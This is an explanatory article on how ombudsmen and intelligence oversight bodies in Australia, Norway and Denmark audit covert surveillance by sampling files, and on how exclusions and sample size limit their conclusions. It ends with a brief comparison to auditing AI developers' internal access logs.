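# Random-sample audits by ombudsmen of secret and privileged powers, and their use for AI developers' internal access

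## Why secret powers are checked by sampling files

Police forces and intelligence services can listen to phone calls, obtain records of who called whom, copy stored emails, search premises and run undercover operations without telling the people concerned. In many democracies, an independent office checks afterwards how they used these powers. Its staff visit the agency, read a selection of the files in which officers recorded what they did and why, and report the results to the agency, to a minister and often to parliament. The office may be an ombudsman, an inspector general, a commissioner or a committee, all of which are called oversight bodies. They oversee privileged access, which is the ability to see or do something that outsiders cannot.

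Most checks on officials start with a complaint, such as a taxpayer disputing a bill or a patient objecting to a hospital's care, which tells the reviewer where to look. Covert powers often prevent such complaints. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, a federal office that inspects police and anti-corruption agencies, explains in *Oversight of the use of covert, intrusive and coercive powers* (2024) that it does this work because a person is often unaware of the surveillance "and cannot make a complaint about or question an agency's actions". Michael Manthorpe, then the Ombudsman, applied the same reasoning to phone data in *Australian Federal Police's (AFP) use and administration of telecommunications data powers* (2021). This data includes the number, time, duration and location of a communication but not its content. Manthorpe wrote that because the owner of the data does not know that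 police obtained it, the law has since October 2015 required his office to inspect agencies' records and report on them.

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that secret surveillance could deprive people of their right to private life without their knowledge, and so without any chance of a remedy. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court concluded that because people cannot bring a case or take part in a review while the surveillance is secret, the review procedure must itself provide equivalent guarantees.

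Notifying people after a secret power has been used on them would let more of them complain, and some laws provide for it. Australian federal police investigating terrorism can search premises under a warrant that lets them notify the occupier later. Without such notice, the cases that come to light are unrepresentative. Born and Leigh, two scholars who compared oversight systems in about 2007, observed that legal challenges are most likely when the state uses intelligence material to prosecute or deport someone. Long-term intelligence gathering rarely leads to a court case. Someone whom the police wrongly suspected, watched for a month and then dropped has perhaps the strongest grounds for complaint and the least chance of learning that it happened. A low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that an agency uses a covert power well, so someone has to check the files without waiting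 for a complaint.

### The ombudsman and other oversight bodies

An ombudsman is an independent official who examines how public bodies treat people and works mainly by report and recommendation. The word and the office are Swedish. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, the forerunner dates from 1713, when King Charles XII had been abroad for almost 13 years and his administration had fallen into disarray. He appointed a Supreme Ombudsman, who answered to him, to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law. The constitution of 1809, adopted after a later king was deposed, gave the Swedish parliament its own ombudsman, independent of the executive and with the power to prosecute officials.

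Complaints played little part at first. The office received about 8,000 in its first century, or some 80 a year, and it also carried out inspections. The balance has since reversed. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Annual Report 2020/21* counted more than 10,000 complaints a year, against 11 inspections in that pandemic year and 51 the year before. The method of inspection resembles wiretap oversight. According to the office's *Inspections and OPCAT*, an ombudsman and staff read files, talk to officials, and send the management a list of errors and remedies. The ombudsmen can still prosecute, but they can also issue critical statements and advisory opinions, according to the office's *A Parliamentary agency*. For covert powers, inspections matter far more than complaints.

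A judge who grants warrants reads the application before the surveillance begins and can refuse it, which an ombudsman reading the file a year later cannot do. The European Court prefers judges for supervision in general because it thinks they offer the best guarantee of independence. But the judge sees only what the agency put in the application, not what officers did with the warrant. Born and Leigh also question the approval itself, because judges in Canada and the United States refused few surveillance applications and long exposure to such material may harden a judge to it. A low refusal rate alone does not show that judges are lenient, since an agency that expects a strict judge will send only strong applications.

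Some powers can be used without a judge's approval. An Australian police officer with the right delegation can approve a colleague's request for phone data, except where the aim is to identify a journalist's source, which may require a warrant. Inspection afterwards is then the main outside check. Inspection can also catch failures at the warrant stage. In one case that the Commonwealth Ombudsman recounts in *Law Enforcement and Integrity Oversight*, inspectors found that a magistrate with no valid appointment had issued two warrants for stored messages. The agency then found a third such warrant and locked away the material from all three while it took legal advice. The Ombudsman does not second-guess an outside judge's decision to issue a warrant. Most file audits are similar legality reviews, which check whether officers followed the rules, not whether using the power was wise.

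An inspector general usually covers a particular agency or group of agencies, and often has a wider brief. Born and Leigh trace the idea to the American intelligence services. In Australia it came from Justice Robert Hope's royal commission, which reported in 1984 on ASIO, the domestic security service. In *The Role of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security*, Jessup (2024) quotes Hope as saying that the country needed an independent person to keep a close scrutiny of the service as well as to look into complaints. The resulting office, IGIS, now covers ten agencies. According to IGIS's *What We Do*, it checks their conduct for legality, propriety and consistency with human rights, so the Inspector-General can criticise conduct that was lawful but improper. Ministers cannot issue general directions to the office, and it can open an inquiry without a request.

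Parliamentary committees consist mostly of politicians, who set the legal framework, monitor budgets and question ministers. They have democratic authority but little time to read files. DCAF's *Intelligence Oversight* (2022), a briefing from a Geneva centre on the governance of security services, notes that work done in secret wins few votes, so elected members have little incentive to do it. Born and Leigh report that only 12 members of the US House of Representatives used their right to read the classified intelligence bill of 2006 before the House passed it by 327 votes to 96. Those who read it could not have used its secrets in the debate.

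Countries combine these bodies. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a 2017 study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), found expert bodies in 16 of the 28 member states, judicial involvement in 17, mostly in approving targeted surveillance, and one or two specialised parliamentary committees in 21. By 2023 FRA counted 18 expert bodies in 27 states. Some institutions also fit more than one category. Germany's G 10 Commission reviews surveillance both beforehand and afterwards, according to the EOS Committee's *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*. In Britain, *Carrying out an inspection*, by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), explains that the judicial commissioners who consider applications now also join inspections. IPCO sees this as useful because the commissioners learn how operations run and can challenge an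 agency's practice face to face.

### One audit in five steps

Suppose a police force made 2,000 requests for phone data last year and an ombudsman has come to inspect them. Each request has a file containing the investigator's explanation of why the data would help, the approving officer's decision and reasons, and a note of what the phone company sent back.

The ombudsman chooses files from a pool, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The force supplies a list of the year's requests, and if the list has 2,000 entries, the ombudsman can choose any of them. If a unit made another 300 requests through a different system and left them off, no sample from the list will include them. Anything that keeps a file out of the pool, whether a law, a request from the agency or a gap in the records, is an exclusion. For example, Manthorpe investigated phone-location requests that police in Canberra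 had made outside the approved process, and whose records had never reached his inspectors. Of 1,713 such accesses between 2015 and 2019, his office could confirm that nine fully complied with the law.

The ombudsman next decides how many files to read. A full review is the most reliable method, but at an hour a file, one inspector would need about a year to read all 2,000. The ombudsman therefore decides to read only 100. Suppose a computer picks them at random.

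The inspectors then check each file against a fixed list of questions. Did the approving officer have the authority to approve? Did approval come before the request went to the phone company? Does the file show that the officer weighed the intrusion on privacy against the value of the data? The inspectors may question staff where the papers are unclear. In this example, 15 of the 100 files contain some fault. Nine have trivial faults, such as a missing reference number. In the other six, the investigator gave no reason for needing the data, and a careful officer would have refused the request. These six files contain material errors, which are errors that could have changed the decision to allow use of the power.

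In the Australian procedure, the inspectors hold an exit meeting after reading the files, so that the agency can start correcting problems immediately, and then send a draft report for comment. The results go to a minister and, in full or in summary, to parliament. The invented ombudsman would report six material errors in 100 files. Because the files were chosen at random, the ombudsman could also estimate that there were about 120 such errors in the year's 2,000 files, though a sample of only 100 leaves a wide range, from roughly 50 to 250.

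The practical value of the audit depends on the last step, the agency's response. In a real case similar to the invented one, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's inspectors found that most of an agency's phone-data records did not show that anyone had weighed privacy. The agency redesigned its request forms to prompt for each point separately, and added a compulsory box for the approving officer's reasons.

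A good response to an audit also looks for the same fault in files the auditor did not open. CityNews' *ACT police illegally accessed metadata* reports that police in the Australian Capital Territory admitted to inspectors that the person who approved 116 phone-data requests, all from a two-week sample period, had lacked the authority to do so. When the police re-examined these in 2018, they found 3,249 more requests from 2015 with the same defect. Because the fault came from one missing delegation, they could trace every affected request, which they could not have done from an error rate alone. ACT Policing's *Statement regarding unauthorised telecommunications data access in 2015* reports that the force made the changes the Ombudsman recommended and retrained its staff. But the inspections had missed a separate fault in the same force's location requests, which were outside the pool of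 files being sampled and came to light two years later.

### Random samples and targeted selections

In the invented audit, a computer picked a random sample of the files, meaning that every file had a known probability of selection, in this case one in 20. Because that probability is known, the auditor can estimate from six faulty files in the sample of 100 that about 120 of the 2,000 files are faulty.

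An experienced inspector may prefer targeted selection, which can find more errors than random sampling but reveals almost nothing about the unread files. Requests made at night, for example, or by a squad with a poor record, are more likely to contain something wrong. Suppose the inspector reads 100 of those and finds 30 material errors, five times as many as the random sample found. The force's total could be as low as 30, if the other 1,900 files are all sound, or in principle as high as 1,930. Nobody can compare this year's 30 per cent with last year's 20 either, because the inspector may have become better at guessing where to look.

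A stratified sample combines the two approaches. The auditor divides the pool into groups, such as night requests and day requests, and draws at random within each, taking a larger share of the riskier group. The auditor can still make an estimate for the whole pool by weighting each group's result by the group's share of the pool.

Many bodies described as sampling files, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, in fact choose mostly by risk. Manthorpe's report refers to inspecting "a sample of records", which a reader could easily take to mean a random sample. According to the office's 2024 guide, where agencies use a power heavily, inspectors read a targeted selection and concentrate on the areas of highest risk, which they identify from what they know of each agency and from problems they have seen elsewhere. That is a sensible use of few inspectors, but an error rate in such a report describes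 only the files they opened, so the public cannot treat it as the agency's error rate.

AI developers now raise a similar problem, because their staff can use models and tools that nobody outside the company can, and the people affected may never find out. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported in January 2026 on a new organisation that calls for independent safety audits of the most advanced models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logs and monitoring systems among the sources that a company's own auditors might read. Logs of staff use are these companies' closest equivalent to a police force's request files.

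## Which files the auditor can reach, and which are left out

Whether a real agency could keep files off the auditor's list, as in the invented audit, depends mainly on how the auditor gets access to them. In Australia, inspectors choose from information the agency supplies. In Norway and Denmark, auditors can search the services' own computer systems, but some files are still out of reach, for reasons that range from a sensible wish to protect a live operation to concealment.

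### Access and notice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can order an officer to hand over information or to come and answer questions. The officer must comply even if another law forbids disclosure, and faces penalties for refusing. The Ombudsman rarely needs these formal powers because agencies usually cooperate.

The weak point of these inspections is that the law requires the Ombudsman to tell an agency's chief officer in advance when one will take place. Around the middle of the year, the office writes to each agency it will inspect and encloses the criteria its inspectors will apply. Before the visit, it asks how the agency used the power during the period under review, and the inspectors use the answer to plan which files to select. They mostly look at finished operations to avoid endangering live ones.

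Advance notice gives an honest agency time to find its papers and make the right staff available, and the Ombudsman invites it to disclose its own mistakes at the opening meeting. But notice also gives a dishonest agency time to hide things. Even without dishonesty, preparation can change what an inspector sees. In 2017 the Danish oversight board checked randomly chosen work stations in two departments of the country's military intelligence service, and most of the staff it questioned said they had erased information before the check. Some of that information probably should have been deleted anyway, so erasing it benefited the people named in it. But the inspectors saw less than they would have found on an ordinary day.

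Norway's EOS Committee, a seven-member body elected by parliament, can avoid this problem for electronic files. According to its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the committee may search the intelligence and security services' systems directly, and it does not tell the services which searches it has made. It made 18 inspections in 2025. An inspection starts with a briefing, where the committee chooses most of the topics and asks the services to report breaches they have found themselves. By law, the committee must not seek more classified information than its task requires, and it must consider national security and relations with foreign powers.

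An auditor may have the legal right to search but still be unable to search effectively. The Norwegian Intelligence Service collects communications that cross the border through fibre-optic cables, and in 2025 the committee had difficulty overseeing this collection. The law distinguishes the content of a message from metadata such as its sender and time, and the service had tried to apply this distinction with purchased software that did not fit its requirements. In November 2025 the committee reported to parliament that the service had stored content unlawfully.

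Denmark's equivalent is Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne (TET), a board of five members with nine staff. It oversees PET, the domestic security service; FE, the foreign and military intelligence service; and a police unit that handles airline passenger data. TET can demand any material relevant to its work and can enter, at any time, any premises from which staff can reach the data. TET's *Redegørelse 2025* (2026), its annual account of its work on FE, explains that the services cannot foresee which cases TET will check because it has direct access to their systems. TET gives notice only when it has to, for example to visit a special site or interview particular employees.

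TET does, however, show the services its risk analysis and audit plan before the year's audits begin. FE may therefore know that TET will look at the deletion of old records, but not which records it will open. TET reasons that the services can then aim their internal checks at whatever it will not cover, and set aside staff to help it. But a service also learns which areas nobody from outside will check that year. TET reduces this risk by auditing low-risk areas too, though less often. In 2022 its rule was to audit them once every five years.

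The Norwegian and Danish arrangements protect much better than the third against an agency that tidies or withholds a particular file, but none of the three protects against a system the auditor has never heard of. TET acknowledges that it can audit only the parts of the services it knows about, so it spends part of each year mapping their servers and networks.

### Why files fall outside the pool

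A file the auditor chooses not to read is different from an excluded file, which the auditor cannot open. In 2025, TET left large parts of FE's work unexamined because it judged that FE was following the law there, but those files stayed in the pool and TET could have opened them at any time. The reasons for leaving a file unread and for excluding it are quite different, and so are the remedies.

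An inspector who asks questions about a running investigation may expose it or appear to be directing it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and Norway's EOS Committee therefore review operations mainly after they end, although the EOS Committee may be briefed on current work and comment on it. For most files this only delays the audit, since an operation that ends in March can be sampled the following year. But if each year's pool contains only the operations that finished in that year, an agency can keep a case out of the audit for as long as it keeps the case open.

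Unresolved legal disputes cause a similar delay. TET generally does not audit matters on which it or FE has asked the defence minister for a ruling. In May 2022 FE asked the minister whether TET could judge its data security against a particular international standard. In March 2025 the ministry sent the question back for further talks without having answered it, and a year later the two sides were still discussing it.

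TET does not audit FE's offensive cyber operations, which come under a different law, though it can check how FE handles data about Danish residents before and after such an operation. A reorganisation can also put files out of the auditor's reach. When Denmark divided its cyber security centre in 2024, part of it went to a civilian agency, and the ministries concerned decided that TET would not audit data handling there.

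Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's human rights institute, recommended in 2022 that TET's remit cover everything the intelligence services do, including coercive measures, PET's use of agents and FE's use of intercepted data. Parliament did part of this. According to TET's report for 2024, a new law was to strengthen the board from January 2025, and a corresponding change was planned for FE. The government consulted on a bill for FE in early 2025. *Høringssvar vedr. ændring af lov om Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste* (2025), the response from the Danish digital policy association IT-Politisk Forening, mostly discusses how the bill would apply the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 judgments on bulk interception. In May 2026, TET listed audits of operational work among its tasks for PET but not for FE.

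**Foreign partners' material.** Intelligence services commonly share secrets on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing them on, and a partner may regard the recipient's auditor as an outsider. The Norwegian committee's duty to consider relations with foreign powers reflects this concern. Files that a service sends abroad can also be hard to reach. TET checks FE's disclosure of processed information about Danish residents, but not its transfers of raw data, meaning intercepted material that nobody has yet examined. TET's remit over FE's handling of personal data also covers people and companies resident in Denmark, so a foreigner whose messages FE intercepts and passes on may appear in no auditor's pool.

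**Lost or unusable records.** Sometimes the auditor has the file and still cannot judge it. TET (Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne) found in its *Årsredegørelse 2021* that FE could not establish exactly when it had collected some of its raw data. A court order that lets FE search for a Danish resident's communications often covers a fixed period, and FE must delete raw data after 15 years unless it specifically decides to keep it. If the time stamp is wrong, nobody can tell from the record whether a search stayed within the court order or whether FE should have deleted the data. Records can also go missing, as did some of the FBI files that should have supported its surveillance applications.

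**Files kept elsewhere.** In 2022 TET could not effectively audit a large amount of information on three sets of FE's shared drives because it could not search their contents. The two had discussed the problem since 2018. FE began work on a solution in 2020, made no progress in the first half of 2022, and then assigned more resources to it. In 2025 TET also found 28 documents about Danish residents in a system that FE's developers used for testing software. FE had deleted them from the live system after TET's audit the year before, but a fault in the process had left the test copies in place.

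Nothing in these examples suggests that FE was hiding the drives or the copies. The Canberra police's unrecorded phone-location requests also lay outside the place where inspectors looked. But an auditor can't tell disorganization from deliberate concealment until someone searches the places the audit left out.

### TET's rule on omissions

Under TET's rules, PET or FE may, in exceptional cases, argue that certain information should be left out of an audit. Only TET can decide, and it must first be able to verify that the information is irrelevant to the audit. Likewise, a service answering TET's written questions may not leave something out because it thinks the information is irrelevant. TET also expects the services to point out relevant material that TET does not know about. Where technical reasons prevent TET from having full access to a system, it expects the services to describe the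 system and how much data it holds.

Under this rule, the auditor has to look at material before agreeing to leave it out of the audit. Checking that a folder contains the canteen accounts is far less intrusive than auditing them, and it stops the service from excluding a file simply by describing it. The smaller intrusion does little to reassure a service worried about leaks, so the rule works only if the service trusts the auditor's staff with the secret.

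The rule on omitting material has two gaps. It applies only when a service asks for the omission, and a service that wants to conceal files will not ask. It also covers only whether material is relevant to an audit that TET is entitled to carry out. The responsible minister settles disputes over whether TET may carry out the audit at all. Denmark has experienced both problems.

### PET's working files

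Before TET existed, the Wamberg Committee checked PET's files. According to the Copenhagen Post, its four members, all prominent in society, had to approve any new file on a person, checked existing files at random, and made sure PET destroyed files that had been inactive for ten years. PET could not open a file on someone merely for belonging to a political organisation.

Between 1965 and 1985, PET kept files on some 25,000 people out of the committee's sight. It classified them as "working files", the papers that officers gather during an investigation, and did not place them directly in the archive. The committee could therefore have checked the archive thoroughly for twenty years without finding any of them. PET kept files on about 6,500 of these people only because they belonged to legal political organisations, a practice the committee was meant to prevent.

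FECL's *Uncontrolled Registration of Foreigners* reports that the committee met about ten times a year at PET's headquarters, and that critics disputed the quality of its spot checks because PET presented the cases to it. If PET did present the cases, the committee was not drawing a random sample even from the files it could see.

The public learned of the working files in 2009, when a commission on PET's conduct during the Cold War published its report. A committee of the Danish parliament, Folketinget, then objected that the Wamberg Committee had been denied access to a number of registrations and sometimes given wrong information. It added that the Wamberg Committee had probably never seen a 1968 Justice Ministry memorandum on PET's registration of citizens. It also said that the justice minister is ultimately responsible when PET breaks the rules.

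PET had a better reason for another store of files that the committee did not see. Under a 1965 agreement with the state archives, it preserved certain files of historical interest that the rule on destroying inactive files would otherwise have removed. The Danish Justice Ministry (Justitsministeriet) received a parliamentary question about these files after the politician Søren Søndergaard took up the matter in 2007. According to the question, PET kept them in locked cabinets that only its archive staff could open, and a search of its ordinary registers would not find them. PET began its reply by describing the Wamberg Committee's control over registrations as complete. Søndergaard had found that PET had held a file on him for about a quarter of a century because of a remark he made in 1983 about attacking the American embassy. An archive can serve historians' legitimate interest in such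 papers and still let the oversight body see how many files it holds and whose they are.

### The Danish affair of 2020

TET began work in 2014 with much better access than the Wamberg Committee had. But in November 2019 one or more whistleblowers gave it a large amount of material about FE that it had not been able to get before. TET investigated, sent a classified analysis to the Defence Ministry on 21 August 2020, and published a short summary three days later. FE-kommissionen, the later commission of inquiry into the affair, quotes the accusations in full.

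For an auditor, the most serious allegation by TET, Denmark's intelligence oversight board, was that the military intelligence service, FE, had repeatedly withheld "central and decisive" information and supplied incorrect information between 2014 and the summer of 2020. TET said this happened during audits and in meetings with the head of FE, and concerned how FE collected and passed on information. TET concluded that its legal checks had therefore not worked as intended. It also alleged that there was a risk of unlawful collection against Danish citizens, that managers tended to shelve possible breaches without telling TET, and that FE had unlawfully handled information about a TET employee. The authorities suspended five people, including FE's head, Lars Findsen, and his predecessor, Thomas Ahrenkiel.

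The commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2021. It found no grounds for believing that FE had generally collected and passed on information about Danish citizens illegally, and no reason to criticise FE or any of its employees over what they had told ministers or TET. It upheld only one small point, about TET's employee. FE had lawfully learned that this person had mishandled classified information, but an FE officer had then improperly mentioned it to a colleague. The officer was not among the five suspended, and the commission did not regard the incident as typical. In Justitsministeriet's *Undersøgelseskommissionen om FE har afgivet sin beretning* (2021), the justice minister, Nick Hækkerup, stressed that the commission had found no basis for criticising either FE or the suspended staff.

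There is good reason to give the commission's findings weight, because its three members agreed on every conclusion and had all the material TET had relied on, as well as extensive further papers from FE and the ministry. The commission worked mainly from documents, since the law allowed it to question witnesses only where strictly necessary. Outsiders cannot assess the findings much further, because the full report is secret, like TET's analysis, and the published summary gives the commission's conclusions on withholding without the reasons.

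A disagreement about the law may explain part of the gap. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne's *Årsredegørelse 2022* records that the commission read the law on FE as putting raw-data collection outside TET's remit. If that reading is right, FE may have had no duty to tell TET about much of that collection, and what TET saw as withholding may have been lawful. This is an inference, and it would not explain incorrect information. TET objected that it had audited raw-data collection since 2015, with the knowledge of FE and the Defence Ministry, and that a narrower reading would conflict with the European Court's case law, including *Big Brother Watch*.

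TET dropped 9 of the 38 audits it had planned for 2022 while it waited for the defence minister to rule. On 16 January 2023 the minister sided with the commission. As a result, TET no longer checks whether FE had a proper reason to collect raw data or weighed the risks before passing raw data to a partner. It still checks that FE does not target Danish residents without a court order and that FE deletes raw data on time. The dispute began with a complaint about missing information, and it left more of FE's work outside the pool, this time through a publicly known ministerial ruling.

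Police arrested Findsen in December 2021 over alleged leaks of classified information, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court ruled that the trial should be partly public. A second commission is now examining the suspensions and the abandoned prosecutions of Findsen and a former defence minister. B.T.'s *Forsinkelse i FE-kommissionens undersøgelse kan trække ud til 2028* (2026) reports that the commission expects to finish by 30 June 2028, and that its chairman blames the delay partly on the classification of central material. Justitsministeriet's *Vedrørende FE-kommission II* (2026) announced the commission's letter setting out the timetable.

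### What missing files do to an error rate

Exclusions limit what an audit can establish, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose an agency created 10,000 files last year, 200 of them are outside the audit pool, and 5 per cent of the other 9,800, or 490 files, are in breach of the rules. The true breach rate is then between 4.9 per cent, if all 200 excluded files are sound, and 6.9 per cent, if all of them are in breach.

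In general, if *p* is the breach rate inside the pool and *e* is the share of all files left out, the true rate lies between *p*(1 − *e*) and *p*(1 − *e*) + *e*. This range is always *e* wide, here two percentage points. Reading more files reduces the sampling uncertainty about *p* but does not narrow the range. An auditor who reads all 9,800 files in the pool still cannot tell where between 4.9 and 6.9 per cent the true rate lies.

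An uncertainty of two percentage points matters more to an agency with a good record than to one with a breach rate of 5 per cent. If only 10 of the 9,800 files in the pool are in breach, the rate there is about 0.1 per cent, but the true rate could be anything from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent, a 21-fold range. So an agency that wants to show the public that it almost never breaks the rules has the strongest reason to exclude few files.

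Quoting a single error rate for the whole agency means assuming, usually without saying so, that the excluded files are like the others. If they are, 10 of the 200 would be in breach and the overall rate would be 5 per cent. The assumption is fair if a disk failure destroyed files regardless of their content, but poor if officers chose what to leave out or if the excluded files come from the most secret operations. If a quarter of the 200 were in breach, the overall rate would be 5.4 per cent.

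Excluding as many files as PET kept in its working files would make an audit's error rate nearly meaningless. FECL cites a justice minister's figure of around 37,000 Danish citizens whom PET had registered in 1972 for reasons other than security clearance. If an audit pool held 37,000 files with no breaches, and another 25,000 files were left out, the true breach rate could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. The 6,500 people listed only for legal political membership would by themselves make it 10 per cent. The two real totals used in this example cover different periods and may overlap, so it only illustrates the scale. The Wamberg Committee could not have worked out even this range, because it did not know there were more files to count.

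### Counting, reconciling and inspecting exclusions

The simplest safeguard is for the agency to record every exclusion with a date and a reason, so that the auditor can count them and publish the range as well as the rate. TET publishes part of the information this would need. It reported nine cancelled audits in 2022, and in its account of 2025 it listed one FE system that TET still could not search properly when people asked it to check whether FE held information on them unlawfully. These figures count audits and systems rather than files, so nobody could calculate a range from them.

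In its 2021 report, TET used the phrase "no basis for criticising" for matters it had been unable to review fully, for factual or legal reasons. An ordinary reader would have taken that as a clean result. From the next report on, TET said instead that it could not make an assessment on the available basis. It also treats obstruction as a finding in its own right. It can use its most severe criticism when something has prevented it from doing its work for a long period and the service has shown no willingness to fix this.

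Counting relies on the agency's honesty, so the auditor also needs to check the pool against records made by others. Phone companies keep their own records of police requests. If a force lists 2,000 requests and the companies have logged 2,300, the inspectors know that 300 are missing and can ask for them by date. Courts know how many warrants they have issued. TET surveys a service's servers itself and compares the results with what the service has told it. In 2022 it also inspected several systems that it had provisionally decided to leave out of its audits, to test that decision. It checks randomly chosen work stations too, because staff may keep material there that never reaches the central systems.

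Reconciliation is much harder when no outsider takes part in the surveillance. When an intelligence service intercepts a satellite signal, no phone company sends a log. If the service passes the data abroad, the only other record belongs to the foreign partner. The oversight bodies of eight countries, including Norway, Denmark, Canada and the United Kingdom, meet in a working group to exchange methods. Comparing the sender's records with the recipient's would be a natural next step, but each body has power only over its own country's services, and both sets of records are secret.

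Where the usual auditor cannot see a file, a second body can inspect it instead. This is the only safeguard that narrows the calculated range. If a security-cleared judge reads all 200 excluded files and finds 20 in breach, the total is 510 and the true rate is exactly 5.1 per cent. If the judge reads only 100 and finds 10 in breach, the range shrinks to between 5 and 6 per cent. A judge who only confirmed that each exclusion fits its stated reason would still make it harder to hide ordinary files among the sensitive ones.

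The independence of the second body matters as much as its access. FE also answers to Denmark's national audit office, the courts, the parliamentary ombudsman and a parliamentary intelligence committee, so the raw data that TET can no longer audit is still subject to some control. But the defence minister, who is responsible for FE, decided that TET should not audit that data. If a minister rejects one of TET's recommendations, the government must at least tell the parliamentary committee.

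Each of these checks could have missed the working files, which no outside record mentioned. Someone inside PET could have reported them, much as whistleblowers took their material to TET in 2019. TET now runs an external whistleblowing scheme for PET, and in 2020 it recommended one for FE.

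## How the sample is drawn and how large it must be

What an auditor can conclude depends on how they choose files from the list. Take again the police force with 2,000 requests for phone data, 120 of which contain a material error. Suppose officers made 200 of the requests at night, 60 of them with errors (30 per cent), and 1,800 by day, also 60 with errors (3.3 per cent). The auditor knows none of this and has time to read 100 files.

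A simple random sample, in which every possible set of 100 files has the same chance of selection, would again contain about six errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the total, but it gives the auditor few examples from which to work out what was going wrong.

A stratified sample might take 40 night requests and 60 day requests, in which the auditor would expect to find 12 and two errors respectively. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size still gives an estimated total of 120 errors. Dividing the 14 errors by the 100 files would give 14 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 6 per cent. The margin around the total is hardly narrower than with a simple random sample, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large group of day files, but the auditor has more than twice as many errors to study and a separate rate for night work. The auditor can stratify only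 by a feature that the list already records for every file, such as the time of the request, and not by whether the officer gave a good reason, because that requires reading the files first.

An auditor who read only night requests would find about 30 errors and miss the 60 made during the day, but those 30 may be enough to make the force change its night procedure.

### The chance of finding a breach

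Often the auditor's main worry is not the exact error rate but whether a serious breach could go unnoticed. Suppose a fraction *p* of the files are in breach. One file picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the pool is large, taking out one file hardly changes what is left, so two files are both sound with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* files are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case the sample contains at least one breach, so the chance of finding one is

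1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of files are in breach, a sample of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one breach. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is the share of files in breach and *n* is the number sampled. This gives *n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*).

| Share of files in breach | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance that 300 random files include at least one |
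|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |

When breaches become ten times rarer, the auditor has to read about ten times as many files to have the same chance of finding one. The formula does not include the size of the pool, so a sample of 299 files gives the same chance of finding a breach in a force with 20,000 files as in one with 200,000, if breaches are equally common in both.

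In a small pool this stops being true, because the inspector does not put files back. Each compliant file removed raises the share of breaches among the rest, so the chance of finding one is higher than the formula gives. For a pool of *N* files with *K* in breach, the first file is compliant with probability (*N* − *K*)/*N*. If it is, the second is compliant with probability (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying *n* of these fractions gives the exact chance that a sample of *n* files misses every breach (the hypergeometric formula). In a pool of 100 files with five in breach, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one takes 45 files, while the simple formula gives 59. A common rule of thumb is to use the exact formula once the sample exceeds about a tenth of the pool. An auditor who uses the simple formula will read more files than necessary, but will not overstate the chance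 of detection.

Both versions assume that the inspector recognises every breach on reading it. An inspector who notices only half of them needs about twice as many files. Both also assume that the auditor draws files individually. If the auditor draws whole weeks or offices, the calculation fails, because breaches often cluster.

### Rare abuses

The third row of the table describes the kind of misconduct that worries the public most. Suppose an agency ran 10,000 database searches last year, and in ten of them an officer looked up a former partner or a neighbour. A random sample of 300 has about a 26 per cent chance of including any of the ten. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 2,590 files, more than a quarter of the pool. If the abuse continued at the same rate for five years, yearly samples of 300 would together have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one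 case.

Targeted selection can work far better than random sampling if the auditor knows where to look. Suppose all ten searches are among 500 that officers ran outside working hours with no case number. An auditor who reads 300 of those 500 is almost certain to find some of the ten. But if the ten are elsewhere, the auditor will find none.

An auditor who splits the work keeps some chance of finding abuse if the guess is wrong, and loses little if it is right. Reading 150 of the 500 suspicious searches, picked at random, still gives a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one abuse if the guess is right. Reading another 150, drawn at random from the remaining 9,500, gives a 15 per cent chance if it is wrong. In that case a purely random sample of 300 would give a 26 per cent chance, and reading only suspicious searches would give none.

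### When the sample is clean

An auditor who reads 300 random files and finds no breach has not shown that the agency's record is clean. If 1 per cent of the files contained breaches, a sample of 300 would come out clean about one time in 20. By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no breach in a random sample of *n* files can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The upper limit is therefore about 3 per cent after 100 clean files, 1 per cent after 300, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

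A clean sample of 300 from a pool of 10,000 files is therefore compatible with almost 100 breaches, though there may be none. The rule gives only the number of breaches above which a clean sample would be surprising. It also applies only to random samples, so an auditor who finds nothing in 300 targeted files has no basis for putting an upper limit on the number of breaches in the other 9,700.

### Measuring a rate and comparing years

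Measuring an error rate takes a larger sample than finding a single error. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin takes four times as many files. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the margin is about four percentage points either way with 100 files, two with 400, and one with 1,600.

Comparing error rates between two years is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. If an agency cut its error rate from 6 to 3 per cent, an auditor would need about 750 random files from each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Few inspection offices read that many files at one agency.

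### Random samples in American tax enforcement

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Tax enforcement is less secret than wiretapping, since taxpayers usually know when the IRS acts against them. But when the IRS refuses someone a document, that person has a smaller version of the same problem, because they cannot read the document to check whether the refusal was right. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2012 Statutory Review of Compliance* (2012) quotes the 1998 law that made TIGTA periodically audit "a statistically valid sample" of these refusals.

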